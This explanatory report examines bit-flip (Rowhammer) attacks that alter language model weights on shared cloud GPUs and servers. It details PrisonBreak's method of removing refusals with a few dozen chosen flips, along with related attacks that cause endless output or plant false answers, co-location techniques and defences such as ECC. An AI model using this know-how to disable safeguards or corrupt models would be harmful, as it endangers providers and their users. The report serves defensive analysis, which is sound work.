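# Threat models for attacks that alter a language model's weights on shared cloud hardware

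## The three assumptions and the shared machines they describe

A bit-flip attack changes a trained model's behavior by flipping a few of the bits that store its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs. The attacker doesn't retrain the model or tamper with anyone's prompts. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers from 2019 onwards and have since applied it to large language models, where changing a few dozen bits among billions of weights, and sometimes only one, can be enough.

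The attacks matter most to companies that rent out computing for language models. In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a provider owns the machines, and its customers, called tenants, rent hosted models or computing power to run their own. Large models need expensive graphics processors (GPUs), so providers have a reason to place several tenants on one server or even one GPU. One tenant's program may then share physical memory with another tenant's model, and if it can disturb that memory, it may be able to alter the model.

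### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes the attacker that a system has to withstand: what they want and know, which parts of the system they can reach, and what rights they have there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. On a shared machine, it helps to treat access and rights separately, because a tenant can use the same memory chips as the victim without having any authority over the host.

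Attackers' goals vary, and the crudest is to wreck the model. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, aim only to reduce it to chance accuracy, the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, remove a language model's refusals, while Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, plant false answers to chosen questions. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, try to give the model a lasting slant on a topic, such as a preference for one brand of cola over another. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, have a more commercial goal, which is to keep the model from ending its answers; on Llama3-8B, one flipped bit made every test prompt run to the maximum length. An attacker can also get overlong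 answers with crafted prompts but has to pay for them, whereas a changed weight makes everyone else pay.

The attacker's goal affects how precise the attack must be. Almost any large error in a sensitive place will wreck a model, but changing one behaviour while leaving the rest intact requires altering particular bits, and finding those bits usually requires knowledge of the weights.

Papers label that knowledge inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know everything about the system, including the training data, and grey-box if they have the weights but not the training data. Most bit-flip papers call the second attacker white-box. In *Rotated Robustness*, which proposes a defence, Liu and Chen (2026) use grey-box for an attacker who has the deployed weights and white-box for one who also knows how the defender has configured the defence. A provider who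 reads that a product withstands grey-box attacks should therefore ask whether the attacker had the weights. The attack papers' usage is the most convenient for hosted models. White-box means knowing the architecture and the weights, grey-box means knowing part of this, and black-box means knowing neither. An attacker who knows the defence and plans around it is called adaptive, whatever else they know.

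### The usual assumptions, stated and unstated

The standard threat model makes three assumptions: the attacker knows the model's weights, runs on the same physical machine as the victim with ordinary privileges, and has no training data. In *TFL*, which is typical of the field, Guo and colleagues assume "white-box access to the target model, including its architecture and parameters", no access to the training data, and a place on the victim's machine, but they do not specify the attacker's privileges. *BitHydra* has the plainest wording on privileges. In it, Yan and colleagues posit "an unprivileged tenant co-located with the victim LLM on a shared physical server".

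The assumption that the attacker knows the weights is often realistic. As Coalson and colleagues point out, many services run openly published models, and anyone can download the same files. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, the attacker sends the service a few queries, uses a fingerprinting tool to identify the open model behind it, then downloads the weights and searches them offline for bits worth flipping. Only the flipping happens on the victim's machine. The assumption fails for a private model, and it is weaker when a tenant has fine-tuned a public one (trained it further on its own data). Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the architecture, though their attack has the cruder goal of ruining accuracy.

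A provider can try to deny an attacker knowledge of the weights and a place on the machine, both of which the attack requires, but guarding the training data does not stop an attack that can do without it. The attacker still needs some data. The search in *TFL* needs a small set of questions with the false answers that the attacker wants, and Coalson and colleagues use uncensored open models to collect sample replies to harmful requests. An attacker can put together either set without help. Some attacks need more than this. Abumandour and colleagues compare their own attack with eight earlier attacks on weights, four of which need test data, wholly or in part.

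Papers mention some assumptions only in passing or leave them out. The memory must contain cells that can flip, and the machine must leave the resulting errors in place. The attacker must also have some influence over where the victim's data lie, because a weak cell does harm only if a useful bit of the model occupies it. Coalson and colleagues are more explicit than most. They assume that the provider has switched error correction off and that the attacker can get the target weights into chosen physical locations. Abumandour and colleagues add that the weights must stay unchanged, because a list of bits worked out for one version of a model is out of date once the tenant fine-tunes the model in service.

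### Weights in memory, and what one flip does

To serve a model, a program reads the weight file from disk into memory and keeps the weights there while it answers requests. On a GPU server, the weights are mainly in the GPU's own memory and otherwise in the server's main memory. They can also move between the two. In the setup that Coalson and colleagues assume, the system copies an idle job's data from GPU memory to main memory and restores it when the job resumes. The weights are usually unencrypted in memory, and normal serving never rewrites them.

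An error in a weight therefore persists at least until the program reloads the model, even though the file on disk is still correct. Reloading does not always remove the error, because the operating system may keep a copy of the file in main memory and supply that copy, errors included, the next time a program asks for the file. A corrupted weight affects every later request. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) contrasts this with the key-value cache, a temporary store of intermediate results, where a corrupted block affects only the requests that share it.

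How much damage follows depends on which bit flips. Language models commonly store each weight as a 16-bit half-precision number, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five bits give the exponent, and ten give the mantissa, the digits that the power of two multiplies. Coalson and colleagues take a weight of about -0.1094, which in this format is

-1.75 × 2^-4.

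Flipping one bit of the mantissa can change a weight from -1.75 × 2^-4, or about -0.109, to -1.875 × 2^-4, or about -0.117. This change of about 7 percent will hardly affect the model. Flipping one bit of the exponent can instead change the same weight to -1.75 × 2^12, which is -7,168. The exponent field is a five-digit binary number whose leading digit counts for 16, so switching that digit from 0 to 1 raises the exponent from -4 to 12 and multiplies the weight by 65,536.

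The error then spreads to the layer's output. The layer multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds up the products, so an error Δw in a weight adds x · Δw to the result, where x is the incoming value. In OPT-125M, a small language model, Liu and Chen traced single-bit failures to one input channel that carried values of around 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between -0.2 and 0.2. Most flips are not amplified this way. When they scattered random errors over the model's weights in 500 trials, 26 trials (5.2 percent) pushed its text prediction past their threshold for catastrophic failure, and most of the others stayed close to normal. An attacker who can make only a few flips therefore needs to know which ones would do the most damage, which explains why so many papers assume the attacker knows the weights.

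Other number formats change an attacker's chances. The bfloat16 format also has 16 bits but gives eight of them to the exponent, and Guo and colleagues note that a flip in the leading exponent bit can produce an infinite value and make the computation fail. Eight-bit integers, a common choice for saving memory, can only represent whole numbers from -128 to 127 before scaling, so no flip can push a weight outside that range, and attackers typically need more flips. However, models that store most weights as small integers still keep a few groups of numbers at higher precision, and Abumandour and colleagues target those.

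### Rowhammer and error correction

Computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as working memory. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row at regular intervals. Accessing one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program accesses a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its charge and its bit can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Process isolation, which stops one program from reading or writing another's memory, doesn't prevent this because the program accesses only memory it is allowed to use.

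A Rowhammer attacker can flip only the bits stored in weak memory cells. These cells are sparse, and their positions and the direction in which each one flips depend on the individual chip. Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 modules of DDR4, a common generation of main memory, that found a median of 33 flippable bits per million. They also consider a far more resistant module, with 0.01 flippable bits per million. They calculate that an attacker who searches one gibibyte of it for weak cells has about a 0.26 percent chance of being able to flip one exact bit. For an attack that can use any bit in a whole group of weights, the chance is at least 94.8 percent on the six image and audio models they tested. How vulnerable the memory must be therefore depends on how many different bits the attack could use.

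Manufacturers have added countermeasures, notably target row refresh, which gives an extra refresh to rows that appear to be at risk. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past it. Guo and colleagues write that the first successful attack on DDR5, the newer generation of main memory, flipped bits on only one of ten modules, and that a later attack, Phoenix, flipped them reliably. GPU memory looked safer for a time because early work found several orders of magnitude fewer flips there than in main memory.

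Error-correcting code (ECC) instead repairs errors after they occur. The memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, and the hardware tests on every read whether the data and check bits still match. The usual scheme can repair one wrong bit in a block. If two bits are wrong, it can detect the error but not locate the bits, so the hardware can only report a fault. Three or more wrong bits can look like a single error somewhere else, and the "repair" then damages another bit. *GPUThor* (2026) presents an attack on GPUs with ECC switched on, and IlSoftware.it's *GPU NVIDIA sotto attacco* reports that some of the attack's multi-bit errors led to faulty repairs.

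Whether ECC is running depends on the card and its settings. On GPUs with GDDR memory, the type common in workstation cards, ECC can slow work by up to 10 percent and take up 6 percent of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) says some users leave it off for this reason, and assumes it is off. ECC turns on automatically on NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it inside the memory chips, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Owners of earlier cards have to check the setting themselves.

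### How tenants share a machine

Co-location means that the attacker's program and the victim's model use the same physical memory device. The GPU attack in *GPUHammer* (2025) also requires both tenants' data to be in the same bank, which is one of the sections into which a memory chip divides its rows. The chance of that depends partly on how the provider shares its hardware.

With virtual machines, software called a hypervisor splits one server into several simulated computers, each with its own operating system. Their tenants may still share memory chips, and *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) bases its threat model on that fact. Containers are lighter and keep each tenant's programs in a closed-off environment, but they all rely on the host's single operating system. Providers often manage containers with Kubernetes, a scheduling system that can also let several containers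 share one GPU.

With time-slicing, tenants take turns on the GPU's processors while their data stay in its memory, so the victim's weights are still present when the attacker's turn comes. *GPUHammer* and *PRISONBREAK* both assume this arrangement. Cloud tools can stop a program from accessing memory used in another tenant's turn, but Rowhammer can still alter that memory by disturbing its physical cells.

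Hardware partitioning goes further and divides a GPU into parts with separate memory, as in NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). *GPUBreach* excludes MIG because it is found mainly on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type of DRAM on which its authors knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack. *BitHydra*, however, cites research that induced bit flips in HBM. Because *GPUBreach* did not test MIG, it does not show whether partitioning would resist an attack.

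### Administrator of what?

The term "unprivileged" can mislead in a cloud, because a tenant who rents a virtual machine is normally the administrator inside it, free to install drivers and reconfigure its operating system. Those rights give the tenant no control over the hypervisor, the server's ECC settings or other tenants' data. Someone with administrator rights over the host would control all of these and could overwrite a model's weights directly, without Rowhammer.

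Ordinary privileges are therefore the rights of a normal tenant, which may include administrator rights within that tenant's own virtual machine. Some papers assume fewer rights. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* requires only a low-privileged account that can run code, and Coalson and colleagues give the attacker user-level rights on the GPU and assume that nobody has compromised the host. If a paper rules out "root", the administrator account, without specifying whether it means root on the host or in the virtual machine, a provider has to determine which before applying the result to rented virtual machines.

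The attacker's ability to run code on the machine is a separate condition. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot run a program that hammers the machine's memory. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, takes the same view in a security notice to its members, and lists shared GPUs and systems where users can run arbitrary GPU programs among the first to check.

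The table pairs each assumption with the kind of defence that would remove it, leaving aside for now the defences' overhead and effectiveness.

| Assumption | Kind of defence that would remove it |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the weights | Serving weights that differ from any public copy, or storing them in a form the attacker cannot predict |
| The attacker's program and the model share physical memory | A separate machine, GPU or memory device for each tenant |
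| A normal tenant's rights are enough | Hosting that accepts queries only and runs no tenant code |
| The attacker has no training data | None, since the attack does not need them |
| The memory has cells that flip | Chips and refresh schemes that resist hammering |
| Errors go uncorrected | ECC, with a response to errors that it detects but cannot repair |
| The attacker can influence where the victim's data lie | Memory allocation that keeps tenants' rows apart or makes placement unpredictable |
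| A few flips change the model's behaviour | Changes to the model that limit the effect of any one bit |
| The altered weights stay in use | Regular integrity checks, followed by a reload from a clean copy |

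## PrisonBreak: removing a language model's refusals on a shared GPU

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. Some users try to get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, which have to accompany every harmful request. PrisonBreak, an attack by Coalson and colleagues, instead removes the refusals from the running model by changing at most 25 bits of its weights in memory. The model then answers most plainly worded harmful requests, whoever sends them. A filter that looks for strange prompts would miss these requests because their wording is ordinary.

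### The threat model line by line

The victim is a company that serves a language model from shared hardware and has tried in good faith to keep the model from giving harmful answers. In the paper's third version, from October 2025, the victim and attacker share a GPU by time-slicing. The system swaps idle tenants' data out to main memory.

The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and needs no training data. Complete knowledge of the model isn't always necessary, since bit flips that work in one fine-tuned model can also work in another from the same base model. The attacker also knows which memory cells can flip. A list of those cells applies to only one GPU, so the attacker has to share that GPU with the victim.

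The attacker has user-level rights, runs programs on the GPU and can steer the victim's weights towards chosen places in memory. Steering the weights is the hardest of these to achieve, and it depends heavily on how the provider has configured the machine. An attacker who wants the harmful answers for themselves must also be able to query the victim's service, which is easy if the service is a public chatbot.

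The attack in PrisonBreak succeeds without compromising the host's operating system. The threat model assumes that ECC is off, but a provider can turn it on for cards that support it.

### From simulated main memory to a real GPU

Coalson and colleagues published the first version of PrisonBreak in December 2024. In that version's threat model, the attacker ran a process or a virtual machine on the victim's server, and the model was mainly in the server's main memory. They mentioned GPU memory only as a possible further route, even though providers mostly run large models on GPUs.

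At that stage, PrisonBreak simulated the bit flips rather than causing them on a real machine. The simulation covered 56 memory modules, 40 of them DDR4 and 16 LPDDR4X, a low-power type. It used earlier research that had measured how many cells in each module could flip. For each module, it placed weak cells at random at the measured density and checked whether every bit the attack needed had a suitable cell. It repeated this 100,000 times. The table gives the share of runs in which every needed bit had a suitable cell, for three models on five of the DDR4 modules.

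| Flippable cells per million | Vicuna-7B v1.3 (5 flips) | Llama3-8B (20 flips) | Llama2-7B (25 flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.4 | 99.6% | 94.7% | 19.4% |
| 3.1 | 96.3% | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Each bit the attack flips needs a suitable cell, so an attack with more flips fails sooner as weak cells become scarce. The attack on Llama2-7B did worse than its 25 flips alone would explain, because many of them each needed a separate cell in the same relative position.

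These figures are for an attacker who chooses the bits first and then looks for cells to match. An attacker can instead list the weak cells first and then search the model only for bits that those cells could flip. Coalson and colleagues tried this on the modules with 1.5 and 0.4 flippable cells per million. On three models, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the altered model answers) was between 79 and 94 percent. Memory with few weak cells therefore gives a provider little protection if the attacker has had time to study it.

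The simulations test only whether enough suitable cells exist. A real attacker must also get the victim's weights onto those cells and make them flip, and the third version attempts both on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. The third version also acknowledges funding for Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar, who had meanwhile written *GPUHammer*. That paper was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a GPU card of this kind, and the third version shares its main assumptions about the host. The change of hardware made the co-location requirement stricter, because attacker and victim must now share a GPU and not just a server.

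### Preparation elsewhere, then a short attack

The attacker does most of the work on their own copy of the model, before attacking the victim's. They search for a small set of bits that, if flipped, would make the model comply with harmful requests. To do this, they estimate which weights matter most to refusing, test changes to those weights one at a time, and keep the most useful one. They then repeat the whole process, because each flip alters the model and makes the earlier ranking of the remaining bits unreliable.

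A candidate flip must make the model more likely to give a full harmful answer while leaving ordinary answers nearly as good as before. Coalson and colleagues added both requirements after seeing simpler searches fail. When the search rewarded only an agreeable opening, the altered models tended to say "Sure" over and over, or to agree and then refuse. Preserving ordinary answers also protects the attacker, because a victim who notices that the model has become worse may reload it.

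The researchers estimate that finding 25 bits to flip in the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 would have taken about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. Their shortcuts reduced this to about nine days. The attacker can run the search on their own hardware or another company's, so the provider can't observe it.

The attacker must do the rest of the preparation on the provider's GPU, testing its memory for weak cells. The test uses only memory that belongs to the attacker's own program, and the victim doesn't have to be present. A provider that monitors for unusual memory activity could first notice the attack at this stage, before any customer's model is at risk.

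Once the victim's model is on the GPU, the attacker moves the chosen weights into the weak memory cells and flips the bits, and can then leave the GPU.

### Results when every chosen bit flips

In the main experiment, Coalson and colleagues edited the model directly instead of attacking the hardware. With 5 to 25 bit flips, they reached attack success rates of 80 to 98 percent on ten open models. These results are an upper limit on what Rowhammer could achieve with those bits, because they assume that every bit the search selects will flip.

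PrisonBreak tested each model with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. Across the eight models in the paper's first version, the average share of replies judged harmful rose from 9 percent before the attack to 89 percent after it. Llama2-7B rose from 1 to 87 percent with 25 bit flips, and Vicuna-7B v1.3 rose from 12 to 94 percent with five.

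The classifier tended to count a reply as harmful when the model kept agreeing to the request but gave no harmful content. This error mainly inflated the score of a simpler bit-flip attack that the researchers ran for comparison. That attack scored 69 percent on average and lowered the models' accuracy by nearly 12 points. The researchers found few replies from PrisonBreak that kept agreeing in this way, and most of those still contained some harmful content.

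On Llama2-7B, the first ten of the 25 bit flips raised the attack's success rate to 63 percent, and the last five added only about five points. A defence that blocks a few flips may therefore still leave a model that answers most harmful requests.

Coalson and colleagues also compared their attack with one that removes refusals by editing a large part of the model. In the first version's tests, that method averaged 78 percent and hardly affected accuracy, but it changed about 2.5 billion weights, far too many for Rowhammer. PrisonBreak flips only a few bits, so each flip has to change its weight drastically, which is probably why it reduces the model's general ability slightly more.

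After the attack, accuracy across the ten models fell by an average of 5.6 points on school mathematics problems, but by only 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The average drop over all six tests was about 2.3 points. A company that checks its model only with general-knowledge questions could easily miss the change, and would have a somewhat better chance of noticing it with mathematics problems.

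The number format affected the attack's success rate more than the size of the model did. On Vicuna-7B v1.3, the attack reached a success rate of 89 to 93 percent with three floating-point formats, including bfloat16. With weights stored as 8-bit integers, it reached 36.5 percent, which is still 24.5 points above the unaltered model. The researchers think that more bit flips might raise this further. They also tested several defences, most of which involve changing the model.

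### Results on a real A6000

Coalson and colleagues ran the hardware test on a machine with a 12-core AMD Ryzen processor, 32 gigabytes of main memory and an A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They found ten memory cells on the card that they could flip. Most of these could change a half-precision weight only slightly, so they used only the two that could change one drastically.

Using these two physical locations, PrisonBreak altered five models and reached attack success rates of 69 to 91 percent, and it lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. The success rates are lower than the 80 to 98 percent of the main experiment, as one would expect when the attacker is limited to two cells, but they are still high enough to make the models' refusals unreliable. The changes lasted until the model was fully reloaded.

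This test is much stronger evidence than the simulations, because bits flipped in a physical GPU and the altered models answered. But it used one card in a laboratory, where the researchers controlled both the attacker's and the victim's use of it. Another A6000 would have different weak cells, and perhaps none that could change a weight drastically. The test doesn't show how many of a provider's cards an attacker could use, or how long an attacker would have to wait to share one of them with a chosen victim.

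### What the host had to allow

The A6000 result depended on five conditions on the host. Tenants shared the GPU by time-slicing, ECC was off, the tenants used a common memory allocator, the system swapped idle models out of GPU memory, and nobody reloaded the model in full. A provider can change all five. Changing any one would have stopped the demonstrated attack or cut it short, although a determined attacker might work around some of these changes.

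Time-slicing puts the two tenants on one card. A provider can prevent this by giving each tenant their own GPU, or by letting jobs take turns only when they belong to the same customer. Other kinds of sharing may also be unsafe. According to *GPUHammer*, tenants' data can also end up side by side when a service divides a GPU finely among many programs at once, as some newer on-demand services do.

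Turning on ECC would be the most direct fix. The ten weak cells were spread over eight memory banks, so most of their flips would have been isolated ones that ECC can correct. However, *GPUThor* shows that this protection isn't complete.

The provider also has to know who controls the ECC setting. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn off ECC on the GPUs attached to their virtual machines, according to *GPUHammer*. A company that rents such a machine and divides the GPU among its own customers is the provider in this threat model, so it is responsible for ECC. The cloud company could help by preventing ECC from being turned off on machines it knows are shared.

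The allocator, the least familiar of the five, is the software that decides which piece of free memory a program receives. Coalson and colleagues and *GPUHammer* both assume that the tenants use the RAPIDS Memory Manager, a library that NVIDIA claims can be orders of magnitude faster than the standard functions for requesting and releasing GPU memory. One way to get this speed is to reserve a large pool of memory in advance and hand out pieces of it on request. When a program returns a piece, the next program to ask may receive it, so if two tenants share a pool, one can influence where the other's data go.

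The practical importance of the A6000 result depends a good deal on whether any cloud provider lets tenants who don't trust each other share a memory pool, which remains an open question. A pooling library like this normally runs inside one program and manages only that program's memory, so someone would have to set up a shared pool deliberately. That could make sense inside a company where several teams share a GPU and want to save time, but it is harder to see why a public cloud would do it for strangers.

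A provider can remove the shared pool that the attack depends on by giving each tenant a separate pool or by using the standard allocator. The second option may not prevent the attack, because *GPUHammer* leaves attacks through the standard allocator to future work and does not establish whether the attack works without a shared pool.

Swapping helps the attacker because each time the system moves a model out of GPU memory and back, its weights may land somewhere else, and any the attacker has already changed stay changed. According to *GPU Memory Swap*, NVIDIA's documentation for swapping in its Run:ai scheduling software, administrators must switch the feature on, first for the whole cluster and then for a group of machines. Swapping works only with NVIDIA's default time-slicing, not with Run:ai's two alternative modes, strict and fair. A customer can also tell the scheduler to keep a model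 off machines that swap.

Most of the uses NVIDIA describes might occur within a single organization, such as running several researchers' notebooks on one GPU, or a language model alongside a training job. In one example, four language models share a server with eight H100s. Those GPUs use HBM rather than the A6000's GDDR6, so a provider can learn little about that server from the experiment. Swapped-out weights are also stored in the server's main memory, where errors can arise in other ways, so a provider who swaps models has to protect both GPU memory and main memory.

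Without swapping, a model that has been unloaded must be loaded from scratch. NVIDIA says this can take several minutes for a large language model, compared with a few seconds at most for bringing back a swapped one. In a separate post promoting the feature, NVIDIA says swapping lets organizations fit their work onto fewer GPUs. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the trade-off is plausible, and it would most affect a provider with many rarely used models. Such a provider could keep swapping for models that belong to one customer and turn it off where customers share a GPU.

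The same loading time affects how often a provider can reload the model. Swapping a model back in is not a reload, because it restores the altered weights. Reloading every night limits the damage to a day, unless the attacker returns. A provider running a busy service could start a clean copy on another machine and redirect traffic to it before stopping the old one, which avoids an interruption but needs spare GPUs.

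### Older models and independent checks

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024 and include versions of Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. In the first version's tests, the Vicuna models, which had been trained only on example answers, needed 5 to 20 flips. The Llama and Qwen2 models had gone through further rounds of safety training and needed 18 to 25. More safety training thus made the attack slightly harder but did not prevent it, and size made no consistent difference. Both patterns come from too few models to give more than a weak hint of how a model trained in 2026 would fare.

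Coalson and colleagues also examined the altered models' internal activity. Earlier research had found a pattern that appears when a model is about to refuse. Attacks that edit large parts of a model erase this pattern, and some jailbreak prompts weaken it. After PrisonBreak, the pattern was still largely present, even though the model no longer refused. A newer model with a stronger refusal pattern would therefore not necessarily be safer, and a monitor that only checks for the pattern could miss the attack.

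Independent confirmation would help, particularly of the A6000 result, because Lin, Qu and Saileshwar contributed to both GPU papers. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, lists PrisonBreak in its attack database as reported by the researchers and claims no independent reproduction. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which plants false answers, provides evidence about somewhat newer models. Promptfoo's *Targeted Bit-Flip Output Control* lists demonstrations of it on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1, again without independent verification. These show that a few flips can still control what such models answer, but not that the same number would remove their refusals.

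## Virtual machines on one server: attacks through main memory

The first version of PrisonBreak placed the attacker in a program or virtual machine on the victim's server, with the model in the server's main memory. Other papers on language models still assume this arrangement, usually citing earlier work to justify it. In *BitHydra*, Yan and colleagues adopt what they call the standard threat model for bit-flip attacks, citing *DeepHammer* by Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) among other papers. They cite several others, including *Flip Feng Shui* by Razavi, Gras and colleagues (2016), for ways of getting a victim's data onto weak memory cells. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, by a different group also cited as Yan and colleagues, cites *BitHydra* to support its own cloud scenario, although the threat model in *BitHydra* assumes that the attacker can flip bits.

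The citations lead back to two experiments on desktop computers, and neither shows a tenant in one virtual machine changing a model in another. Razavi and colleagues altered one virtual machine's memory from another but did not attack a neural network. Yao and colleagues altered neural networks, but their attacker and victim shared an operating system.

### Flip Feng Shui and merged memory pages

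Servers that run many similar virtual machines hold a lot of duplicate data. To save memory, the host can look for identical pages (blocks of memory, typically four kilobytes each), keep one copy and let every virtual machine read it. If a virtual machine tries to change a merged page, the host first gives it a private copy. Rowhammer bypasses this safeguard because it flips bits in the page without writing to it.

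Razavi and colleagues used page merging to control where the victim's data lay in memory. The attacker creates a copy of one of the victim's pages and gets the host to merge the two, so that the victim's data end up on a weak cell. The attacker must know exactly what the page contains, but needs no software flaw and no rights over the host.

The test machine was a desktop with an Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of DDR3, the generation of memory before DDR4. It ran two virtual machines with 2 gigabytes each. The researchers targeted the file that lists the cryptographic keys accepted for remote login to the victim's virtual machine. Flipping one bit of a listed key often weakened it so much that the attacker could compute the matching private key and log in.

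The attack worked the first time in 252 of 300 automated runs. The key stayed unchanged in 29 runs and changed in an unplanned way in 19. The median time was 5.3 minutes, and no run took longer than 12.6 minutes. The memory was DDR3, which was often vulnerable. According to *Flip Feng Shui*, VUSec's page on the attack, the original Rowhammer paper found that more than 85 percent of DDR3 modules could suffer bit flips.

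A published language model would meet the main condition of this attack, because anyone can download its weights and learn what the victim's pages contain. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights fills about four million pages, so an attacker would have many to choose from. If a tenant fine-tunes all the weights, those pages change, and the host can no longer merge them with pages from the public copy.

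Altering a model would still be harder than altering a key. Razavi and colleagues needed to flip one bit in a small file, and many different bits would have worked. *PrisonBreak* used 5 to 25 chosen flips, but *BitHydra* needed only one on Llama3-8B, so its goal of making a model answer endlessly is more plausible for an attack through main memory.

### DeepHammer and the shared file cache

Yao and colleagues ran their attack on a desktop with an older Intel i7 and one or two 4 GB DDR3 modules. The attacker ran an ordinary program, knew the victim's weights, and had read-only access to the weight file.

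When two programs open the same file, the operating system normally keeps one copy in its in-memory file cache, and both programs use it. The attacker could read the weight file to influence where this shared copy was stored, then flip bits in the copy. The victim's program kept using the altered copy.

The researchers attacked 12 combinations of model and test set, ten for classifying images and two for recognising spoken commands. All the models stored their weights as 8-bit integers. Between 2 and 24 bit flips reduced each model's accuracy to about the level of guessing or lower. Two flips reduced the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, from 72 percent to 0.19 percent on a test with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 needed 23 flips for a similar result. By contrast, 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of another model, ResNet-20, by less than one percentage point.

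Missing a chosen bit could spoil the attack. Flipping extra bits could also spoil it, because the extra flips tended to restore some of the accuracy the model had lost.

The attack took less than ten minutes in every case, but finding the weak cells beforehand took about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks. The attacker has to repeat this search if either the attacker or the victim moves to another server. After a restart, the weak cells are still in the same places, so a check of a few minutes is enough to update the list.

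The test memory was very weak, with about 600,000 bits that could flip. To estimate how the attack would do on better memory, the researchers repeated the search for four models using only a random share of those bits. With 0.1 percent of them, the attack still succeeded against two models. It failed against ResNet-20, the smallest, whose 270,000 weights offered few alternative targets. A language model has thousands of times as many weights, so memory with few vulnerable bits might protect it less.

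The attack in *DeepHammer* depends on the attacker and victim sharing a file, which separate virtual machines ordinarily don't do. Each virtual machine has its own file cache, so the attacker would need another form of sharing, such as page merging or a file that the host shares with both. Containers are closer to the experiment's setup because they use the host's operating system. A provider that saves space by sharing one read-only copy of a popular model among many tenants' containers may recreate the conditions of *DeepHammer*.

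### Getting onto the victim's server

A cloud customer can't normally choose a particular physical server, but can rent many small virtual machines and keep the ones that land on the server they want. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues first measured how well this works on Amazon's EC2 service. They used network addresses to work out where a target was likely to be. Amazon later blocked the simplest version of this method, and private virtual networks made the rest ineffective.

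Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, asked whether attackers could still succeed at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and carried out at least 190 runs at each. For comparison, they calculated an attacker's chances if a cloud placed every virtual machine at random. If the victim has machines on v of a data centre's N servers and the attacker starts a machines, the chance of at least one match is

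1 − (1 − v/N)^a.

With 1,000 servers, an attacker who starts 20 virtual machines has about a 2 percent chance of sharing a server with a victim who has one, and about a 33 percent chance with a victim who has 20. Success rates on the real clouds were much higher, up to ten times as high. The researchers had chosen 1,000 servers to favour the attacker in the comparison, as even the smallest Amazon data centres reportedly had around 50,000.

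Two newer studies examine serverless computing, in which customers upload small programs called functions and the cloud company decides where to run them. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested Google Cloud Run, and *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Azure Functions. Both exploited how these services spread a busy customer's functions over many servers.

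| Study | Service | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon EC2 | About a 40% chance of reaching a chosen target's server | A few dollars |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Amazon EC2, Google Compute Engine, Microsoft Azure | Up to 10 times the success rate under random placement | Up to $114 less than under random placement |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | Heroku, a service for hosting web applications | 6 of 10 attempts | None |
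| Zhao and colleagues | Google Cloud Run | At least one of the victim's instances every time, and 61–100% of them across three data centres | About $23 to occupy 904 servers at once |
| Shao and colleagues | Azure Functions | 5 of 5 attempts | Under $25 for all the experiments |

An attacker with little money can therefore share a server with somebody on a large public cloud, and often with a chosen victim. But these studies mainly covered spying on a neighbour, which can take less time than Rowhammer. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator of serverless clouds, counts an attempt as successful if attacker and victim share a server at any point while their functions run. The attacker in *DeepHammer* needed hours on the same machine to find its weak cells. Cloud Run may remove a function that has been idle for about 15 minutes, although an attacker could keep it busy. A rented virtual machine suits Rowhammer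 better because it stays in place until its owner stops it or the provider moves it.

The researchers could also confirm their success more easily than a real attacker could. In the Azure experiment, they owned both accounts and ran the same identification program in each. An attacker who wants to share a server with somebody else's language model has to confirm that they do without access to the other account. Varadarajan and colleagues did find a way to detect some web servers from outside, even behind a system that distributes requests among several machines.

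None of the five results concerns a server that hosts a language model. The cheap functions in the newer studies run on ordinary processors, and a provider probably keeps its GPU servers in a separate group, where the smallest rentable share costs far more. The $25 figure applies best to a small model that runs on ordinary processors alongside other customers' programs. For a large model on a GPU server, the cost of co-location through main memory is unknown.

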